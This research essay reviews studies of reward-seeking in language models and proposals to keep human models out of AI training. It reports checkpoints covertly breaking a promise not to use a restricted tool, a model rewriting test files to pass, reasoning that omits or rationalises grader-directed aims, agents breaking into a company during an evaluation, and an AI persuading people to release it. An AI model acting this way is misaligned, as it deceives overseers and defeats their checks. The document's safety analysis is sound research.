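A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that thinks about its grader but does not act on those thoughts is not reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, including researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

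In one comparison, the belief is about how to build a list in the programming language Python. A programmer can use a loop that adds one item at a time or a compact expression called a list comprehension. Both work, so a model has little reason to prefer one apart from style. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same programming problems, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and calculated

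gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 70% of solutions and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model sided with the users.

Language models wrote the documents, about 9,200 for each copy. The documents included a script for a screencast in which an engineer tells colleagues what OpenAI's graders look for, and a transcript of a company meeting about a rule on quotation marks from OpenAI's leadership. None was supposed to show an AI model following a preference, because the copies might then have simply imitated that model.

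The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt instead, but a model might disbelieve them there or treat the prompt as a test. They had also tried documents about only one party's preference, but this failed because models drew conclusions about the other parties. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions. Giving the grader and another party opposite preferences prevents this, because a model that follows the grader then cannot be doing so on the other party's behalf.

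To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think their training had not fully overcome that preference.

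### The promise and the edit tool

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same capabilities-focused training of o3. They tested three aspects of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gaps in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tasks, including a set of ordinary programming exercises.

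The researchers then tested a morally significant preference. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the rights to use the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

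| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high at the late checkpoint when the grader rewarded completion as when it rewarded honesty, compared with about twice as high at the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint already broke the promise in close to 87% of cases before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It mostly stopped breaking promises when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task done. The gap also widened from the early to the late checkpoint on a version of the log task.

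The documents for this experiment described similar situations, in which a constraint blocks a task and an agent either covertly violates the constraint or admits failure. A model could therefore apply what it had learned with little further inference. This similarity does not explain why the late checkpoint responded so much more strongly than the early one, because both learned from documents with the same content.

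Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the increase in the coding-style experiments. The checkpoints were about equally good at recalling the preferences when asked directly, but the late one brought them up more often while working. When the researchers kept only samples that recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, though this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of ten of the task sets. The researchers also acknowledge that a model that thinks more about software might think of graders more readily than of users. They suggest testing this by setting the grader in conflict with the official Python style guide, but have not done so.

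These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show that the released o3 would break its promises at such rates. The results also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

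### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, rewarding it whenever its solution passed automated tests, regardless of the steps it took. The model learned to get the reward by rewriting the test files. This is reward hacking, which a model can do without seeking reward in general. For example, it might learn a single trick, such as telling the test program to skip the difficult tests, without any idea that something is scoring it.

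Højmark and colleagues gave this model and the original gpt-oss-120b the same documents about coding style. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the reward hacker. The documents never mentioned rewriting test files, and comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating, so the model seems to have learned a general readiness to do whatever the grader likes, beyond the trick itself. In a similar experiment with Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had absorbed its training less thoroughly.

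Redwood's model became much more sensitive to its grader even though it received only outcome feedback. The grader was a program, so this does not contradict Garrabrant and Shah's point about process feedback, which concerned information about people.

### What written reasoning can hide

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflict in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not favour it consistently more than the early one. When the conflict was in the user's message, the late checkpoint's gap against users was 69 points, compared with 56 for the early one. When the conflict was in the system's or developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

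The researchers think the late checkpoint's metagaming distorted this measurement, because it reasoned at length about what the evaluation might be for. They also say it had become worse at following instructions in general. They prefer the fine-tuning method partly because its results matched their expectation that reward-seeking grows during training, but that was the claim they were testing. The experiments with reward hackers support the method better, because there the researchers had independent grounds for expecting a difference and the method found one.

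The transcripts were inconclusive. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but a language model that reviewed the transcripts judged the final action to be aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The written reasoning probably left out this aim in some cases, although the reviewing model also made errors. Both rates were nearly the same at the early and late checkpoints, while the gap from fine-tuning grew considerably.

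A model may also think about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Pushing the internal activity of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is good evidence that the model used the representation, but not that the representation had anything to do with people.

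An increase in written reasoning about graders can also be misleading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason made them exploit flaws in their tasks more often on all but one of its evaluations. The trained models also wrote more about considerations relevant to such exploits, but the earlier versions might have considered the same things without writing them down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether o3's metagaming fell on the log task because safety training gave the model better reasons for being honest or because it taught the model to stop writing about oversight.

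Even when a model's reasoning agrees with its action, the reasoning may be an excuse. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, to follow a short set of rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. By the end, it gave harmful answers about as often as a copy that had received only the second training. But it first argued that its rules did not apply in 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other copy. For instance, it argued that a home-made knife was only a small weapon. An elaborate theory about what the developers want could also be an excuse for an action that training had already made likely.

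### Whether modelling a grader is modelling a person

A test script has no beliefs, and fatigue or trust in the model cannot affect its verdict. Højmark and colleagues' documents mostly present the grader as a similar automated system, one that has learned to associate certain styles with good code. A model could produce the entire gap in coding style without knowing anything about people. It would need only a stored fact, such as that the grader rewards single quotes, and a habit of doing what the grader rewards.

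The other results fit this simple explanation. When the fine-tuned o3 checkpoints mentioned anyone's preferences, they almost always mentioned the grader's and hardly ever those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Training greatly increased the effect of the grader's preferences but changed comparatively little about how the model chose between users and leadership, the people in the experiment. If training had mainly taught o3 to pay closer attention to what people want, the gaps between the grader and users should have shrunk, but they grew.

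Some automated graders carry information about people. Reward models are fitted to human ratings, and a program's hidden tests reflect what their author thought to check. A model that expects most testers to try an empty list but forget negative numbers has learned a task-bound model of programmers. When the tests cover everything in the specification, this knowledge stops being useful, and the model does best by writing a correct program.

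Some transcripts suggest something richer than a task-bound model. In the survey task, o3 reasoned that it could lie because the safety board could not check its private answers, and then that a hidden evaluation might compare the two copies. In this case o3 was tracking what different observers know. In an experiment that put the conflict in the prompt, the late checkpoint worked out that double quotes would please the grader. It then considered that the exercise might be testing whether it would obey OpenAI's leadership even if that lowered its grade, and it submitted single quotes. In a similar case, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, considered whether the grader's stated preference was a trap.

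The quotation-mark reasoning has several layers: the grader has a preference, someone has told the model about it, and that person may have done so to find out what the model will do. A stored fact about quotation marks cannot produce this reasoning, because it contains nothing about why anyone would mention the grader. But a slightly longer rule might, such as "prompts with conflicting authorities are usually tests, and the senior authority should win." Sarangi and Salam's models answered questions about nested beliefs well, apparently without reasoning about beliefs, so language with these layers is not enough to show that a model understands the people it describes. Højmark and colleagues also found that cases as clear as the quotation-mark one were rare in o3. Its reasoning much more often shifted between theories about the evaluation, and they could not tell which theory had led to the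 final action.

A better test would adapt the method of opposite beliefs so that the documents contain no preferences. They would describe a human reviewer at the company where the model works. One copy of the model would learn that she reads the full record of the agent's commands, and the other that she sees only its final report. A model with only stored preferences would have nothing to look up. A model that represents what she knows should change several behaviors at once, such as whether it admits to breaking a promise, how much it explains in the report and which questions it expects from her.

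Researchers could repeat this with a program in place of the reviewer. If the model behaved the same way, it might be using a general notion of detection that covers both people and machines, like the one Andrews suggested for chimpanzees. To test whether it uses facts about human psychology, researchers would have to vary something in the documents that matters only for people. One copy could learn that the reviewer reads its reports first thing in the morning, and the other that she reads them after reading two hundred others. If the second copy hid its mistakes in the middle of the report when a person would read it, but not when a script would, it would probably be acting on a belief about human attention. If its model of people is general, the same belief should also affect how it writes a long email or schedules a meeting.

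Running these experiments at early and late checkpoints would show whether training on automated graders makes a model rely more on its knowledge of people. Finding no effect would be harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Even then, their models did not always recall the new beliefs in complicated tasks. They also warn that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise behave.

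## Proposals to keep models away from human data

A system can exploit a reviewer's habits only if it has information about them. Developers could therefore try to keep information about people out of its training, rather than control how it uses that information later. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Kumar and Garrabrant, argues for this approach but also explains why it would be difficult.

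### The transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a team that wants an AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The team isn't sure the AI is safe, so it first runs the AI in isolation on data from made-up cities, including some outlandish ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The team then has to decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

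Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far planners can trust an AI's transit design depends partly on whether the AI has a human model. The planners can only check whether the design looks good to them. An AI that understands transit but not people will make a bad design look good only by accident, whereas an AI that also knows what planners find convincing can do it regularly. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit and compare it to an exam, which is a better test of pupils who studied the subject than of those who studied past papers.

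Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 30% of the AI's designs are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to the team. If 20% of the bad designs also look good, then

P(good | looks good) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

If knowledge of planners lets the AI make 80% of its bad designs look good, the probability falls to about 33%.

This calculation assumes that knowing about people doesn't improve the designs. But a transit designer needs to know when people travel and how far they will walk to a stop. If this knowledge doubled the share of good designs to 60%, the probability would rise back to about 63%, even with 80% of the bad designs looking good. The audit argument is more persuasive for transistor design than for transit design. A task-bound model might also avoid much of the problem, because an AI can know how far passengers will walk without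 knowing which arguments persuade planners.

Keeping human data out of the AI's training does not make the audit fully independent. If the team rejects a design, it will probably change the AI and try again. Suppose a hidden flaw makes every version produce bad designs, each with a 20% chance of passing the audit. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this selection pressure but consider it weaker than the pressure inside training, which acts far more often.

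Their other main concern is bugs. If a programming error reverses an AI's objective, the result is probably worse when the objective concerns people's preferences than when it concerns puzzles. If an AI correctly represents human values and tries to satisfy them, someone could also influence it by threatening those values. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. These risks mostly involve rich models of people, so they give little reason to worry about something like Maia.

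### A line that overseers could police

Garrabrant later thought the post had left out the strongest reason to avoid human models, which was the oversight problem he raised with Shah in 2021. Because of that problem, a rule against thinking about people at all is much easier to enforce than one against thinking about them harmfully.

Suppose an overseer finds that a transistor-design network keeps track of which engineers check calculations. Under the stricter rule, this is enough reason to stop the network. If an assistant that explains circuits to engineers keeps track of the same thing, it may be using the information to decide how much working to show, or where an error would go unnoticed. The overseer then has to find out what the information is for, which is a much harder job.

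Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a system's legitimate work gets closer to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about oversight in general. He mentioned looking for internal signs of deception and examining what a system would have done in other circumstances. The probes that read users' age and education from a chat model's activity give his optimism some support. But those researchers knew which attributes to look for, while Garrabrant's rule requires a detector for any kind of human modelling. A detector trained on facts about people may also supply those facts itself instead of reading them from the model.

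The rule would be useless for an ordinary pretrained language model, which would break it constantly. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore advise developers to decide early whether modelling people is a good idea, and then either do it very well or avoid it entirely. In practice, avoiding it entirely has to mean keeping it below some threshold, because almost any useful task reveals something about the people who set it.

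### Restricting the model or the data

One way to set such a threshold is to specify which models of people a system may have. Eliezer Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie, described on the online reference site Arbital, takes this approach. A genie here is an AI that carries out tasks for its operators. A behaviourist genie, named after the psychologists who avoided discussing inner mental states, may model minds only with methods from an approved list. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, it could still understand the material world very well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology.

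A behaviourist genie could have task-bound human models. For example, it could learn that demand for electricity rises at six in the evening without representing what people want when they get home. This limit would be hard to enforce. As Arbital points out, developers would need to recognise every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans only partly affect, such as copper prices and road layouts.

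Arbital describes two broad designs. In one, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved method. In the other, developers use algorithms they already understand, prevent the AI from improving itself, and approve each new subject by hand. If the AI raised one new subject involving people per second, the developers would have to check 86,400 requests a day. Paul Christiano commented under the page that the idea might become relevant one day, but that this seemed too unlikely to deserve attention while there were more urgent things to consider.

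In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered restricting the data instead. He described an ideal he called the "leakproof singularity", in which developers create advanced AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He argued that information about people must not enter that world either. An AI far more intelligent than humans could work out much of their psychology from their writing or from talking to them, and then persuade them to release it. Developers would therefore have to withhold human texts, avoid talking to the AI, and remove quirks in the simulation that might reveal anything about its designers.

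Chalmers concluded that perfect isolation is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useful only if people observe it, and once they do, it has some effect on them. He also expected a vastly superhuman AI to find clues its designers had missed. But he thought imperfect isolation was still worthwhile for early systems, because developers could study them before allowing limited communication. That communication would start to give the AI the information about people that the simulation had kept from it, so the isolation would protect developers mainly while they were deciding whether to trust the system.

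### Science without people

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a less extreme proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it models nothing else. Unlike Chalmers's simulated AI, it would work on problems that people want solved. Hubinger hoped that without models of people, the system would be much less able to deceive them. He also suggested that modelling agents might make a system more likely to become an agent itself, so avoiding human models could make it easier to control.

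Hubinger did not think that restricting the subject matter would be enough, because a system that thinks only about engineering might build a second system that thinks about other things. He also expected the most capable STEM systems to be dangerous if nothing prevented them from developing their own goals, since those goals could conflict with people's. This resembles Shah's reason for doubting that a technical task would keep a very capable system ignorant for long.

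Process feedback from human overseers can also reintroduce information about people. Developers of a STEM system could train it on measured results alone and use human judgements only to decide whether to deploy it, but its reasoning would then be harder to follow. Garrabrant wanted researchers to investigate both kinds of risk.

Even without human feedback, technical data contains traces of its makers. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that puzzles carry information about the people who designed them. A collection of transistor designs would show what engineers chose to measure, where they rounded numbers, and which approaches they abandoned. A system could learn from this that engineers like round numbers, but it would have much more trouble learning that they relax when an argument sounds confident. Such traces would therefore probably support only a task-bound model in a system of modest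 ability, though a much more capable system might infer more from them.

### Why Christiano rejected hiding information

In 2021, Christiano considered the related idea of hiding facts about people, and some details of the training process, from an AI so that it could not easily predict its evaluators. The aim was to avoid the instrumental policy, in which an AI answers with what a human would say instead of what it knows. An AI with no information about people would have no model of them to reuse.

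Christiano thought some information about people would inevitably reach the AI, because the objects people make reveal how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. The AI might then learn a mixture of the honest and instrumental policies, using whatever it knew about people to improve its guesses. He said that moderate leakage might be fine but would make him quite uncomfortable.

His second objection applies even if nothing leaks from the environment. An AI can also reach something like the instrumental policy by learning to translate from its own picture of the world into the picture a human would have. The training answers provide enough information for this, without any earlier data about people. Suppose evaluators can see a diamond only through a camera, but the AI also has data from a pressure sensor underneath it. If someone has tampered with the camera, the evaluators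 may say the diamond is there when the sensor shows that it is gone. By comparing their answers with the observations, the AI can learn that they believe the camera.

Christiano also disliked relying on secrecy. Cryptographers try to build systems that remain secure even when an attacker knows how they work, as long as a key stays secret. Hiding human psychology from an increasingly capable AI is more like hoping an attacker never learns how the system works. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of both people and its own training. But he accepted that hiding information would invalidate his particular arguments for why honesty is hard to train, and he was willing to revisit the idea if other approaches failed.

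His objections matter less for systems that never have to answer questions about the world in human terms. A network that outputs only transistor designs, scored by a simulator, has no human answers to imitate. But Christiano wanted AIs to report what they know, which becomes more important as their work gets harder for people to check.

### How many bits a useful goal requires

A comment under the 2019 post argues that useful systems need a lot of information about people. It treats training as a choice among possible behaviours or goals. Each bit of information about what people want halves the remaining options, so picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 bits. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies relatively few bits. If it ruled out three quarters of the million options, it would supply 2 bits and leave 250,000.

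The commenter concludes that the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most information about what humans want, which requires understanding humans very well. On this view, much of the safety research that appears to do without human models can do so only because it addresses safety and not usefulness. For example, researchers can study how to confine an AI without deciding what it should do for anyone.

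The argument is convincing about the amount of information but not about its form. When engineers write a simulator that rewards fast, small and efficient transistors, they put many bits of information about what they want into the training signal. The network can use all of this information without representing the engineers or the fact that anyone wants anything. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest doing this more widely by having people, or systems without human models, turn useful tasks into precise ones that don't refer to people.

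This is much easier for some tasks than for others. The engineers can measure switching speed in a simulator, but a town that wants help agreeing on where to build a school has nothing comparable. Even technical specifications tend to be incomplete. If the engineers forget to include manufacturing cost, the network may design transistors that perform well but are too expensive. An AI that understood engineers could guess that they care about cost, whereas a network without a human model would need someone to notice the omission. As tasks become more varied, there are more omissions, so it becomes more useful for an AI to learn what people generally care about.

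The same comment also raises doubts about whether developers could accept lower performance. Less useful systems might be acceptable under strong international coordination, or if one group had a very large lead. In the second case, the group would have to use its AI to secure that lead. The AI could not predict how society would respond to its plans, so people would have to make those predictions.

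In 2021, Garrabrant thought that developers might be able to build a system that only solves physics problems, and that such a system might be safer and might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. He did not think all of this was likely, but he thought the chance was high enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each part and preferred to improve the methods developers already used. They disagreed more about how good the alternatives were than about whether the plan would work.

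Another drawback Hubinger identified is that a STEM AI could not help with research on making other AIs serve people's interests, because that research is partly about people. It might speed up technology, including technology for building more dangerous AIs, without helping anyone control them. He suggested using it for projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but he was unsure how much this would achieve.

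### AlphaFold and Absolute Zero

Some systems already do valuable scientific work with very little information about people. When Garrabrant said he wanted to know whether superhuman scientific work was possible without humans, Shah offered AlphaFold as an example. DeepMind's program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it learned to do this largely from structures that scientists had measured. The data reflect which proteins scientists chose to study, but the shapes themselves do not depend on human beliefs.

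AlphaFold shows that Kumar and Garrabrant's approach can work when there is plenty of data and the correct answers come from nature. But it does much less than a STEM AI would, since scientists still decide which proteins matter and what to do with the predicted shapes. Shah said he would probably bet against developers training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from humans, because learning from people seemed much easier than rediscovering how to reason.

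A more general attempt to do without human examples appears to contradict him. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on programming problems that the models made up themselves. The model has to work out a program's output from its input, its input from its output, or the program itself from examples of inputs and outputs. A computer checks the answer by running the code, so people don't have to write the problems or grade the answers.

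The same model proposes problems and solves them. It earns 1 for a correct solution, and its reward for proposing a problem depends on how often its own attempts succeed:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The model earns 0.75 for proposing a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves in seven. This encourages it to propose problems that are difficult but not impossible.

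After this training, two models with 7 billion parameters scored 10.9 and 15.2 points higher on mathematics, although they had practised only on code. They also beat earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-selected problems, by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and coding.

But "zero data" describes only this last stage. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen and Llama models, which their developers had pretrained on large amounts of text, much of it written by people. The choice of starting model made a considerable difference. A Qwen model specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, and among the specialised models, larger ones improved more. A network with no pretraining would hardly ever write a working program, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

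The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can get much better at reasoning without new information about people, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to reason without human text in the first place. Any model of people the system had at the start may also have survived, since the reward didn't penalise having one. The later training could even reward a limited kind of mind-reading, because the model benefits from predicting which problems its own solver will find difficult. The solver is not a person, but predicting what it will find difficult is close to the reasoning about agents in general that Garrabrant found somewhat frightening.

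Zhao and colleagues also report that the version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote worrying chains of reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". A model's reasoning therefore still needs to be checked even when people are taken out of the final stage of training.

### Replacing the pretraining text

Developers would have to change pretraining to avoid human models from the start. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program would be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. The program could generate physical objects, mathematical structures or simple computer code.

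Synthetic text from an existing language model would not have the same effect. If a model trained on human writing produces a million stories about quarrels, another model can learn from them how people quarrel. Removing human authors matters only if the data no longer depends on what they knew about people.

Data from a simple program avoids that problem but may teach too little. One could test this by pretraining one network on human text and another on generated code and mathematics, then giving both the self-generated problems from *Absolute Zero*. If the second network caught up, developers would have a plausible way to train general reasoning without human text. If it did not, the result would suggest that human text provides something the generated data lacks, but it would not show whether that is knowledge of people, knowledge of the world, or just examples of careful reasoning.

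### Filtering out dangerous biology

A less drastic method is to keep human text but remove selected subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using all the data for some models and filtered versions for others.

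The filter's first stage searches for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the two-stage version, a small language model then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document flagged by the word list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

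Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the material when the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, typically fail within several hundred steps.

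This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep information out of a model, but filtering has limits. The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so an attack with more data might succeed. The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. Combining filtering with a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material helped, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together.

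### From biology to psychology

Applying the same method to human psychology would be much harder, because documents about other subjects also contain knowledge of people. A filter could remove every textbook that explains confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), but the model would still read a vast number of arguments in which people display it. The model could learn to predict the bias from those arguments without learning its name.

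A word list would not work for filtering out human data, because people write "want", "think" and "afraid" about almost everything, whereas few documents outside biology and medicine use the word "pathogen". Removing every document that depends on someone's beliefs or feelings would leave mostly code, mathematics and dry technical writing. The developers would then be close to building Hubinger's STEM AI and could no longer assume that the filter would leave other abilities intact.

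The result on retrieval is also more worrying for psychology than for biology. Most users have no reason to give a model instructions for handling a dangerous virus, but anyone who talks to it reveals something about people. If conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the 300 million tokens in the fine-tuning attack would equal 300,000 conversations. A developer who trained an assistant on its users' messages could exceed that without trying to teach it psychology.

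A narrower filter might be more practical. Developers could remove only documents about how AI companies train, grade and monitor their models, and keep ordinary knowledge of people. This resembles the part of Christiano's idea about hiding the training process. Such documents are easier to identify than documents that reveal human psychology, and a model trained without them might have less information about what its overseers can see.

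Even so, the filter might have to be extremely accurate. If a dataset has 500 million documents and one in a thousand discusses AI training, a filter that catches 98% of those would still miss 10,000. Højmark and colleagues needed only about 9,200 documents to give a model new beliefs about its grader. However, they used them in concentrated fine-tuning, and the same number scattered through pretraining would probably have less effect.

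The narrower filter would also leave the model able to infer some of what it had not read. A model that understands employees and managers could guess that a company checks only some of its work. Researchers could test how much the filter helps by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same human ratings and counting how many ratings each needs before it can predict which errors the raters will miss. If both needed about the same number, the filtered model's remaining general knowledge of people would be enough to make up for the removed documents.
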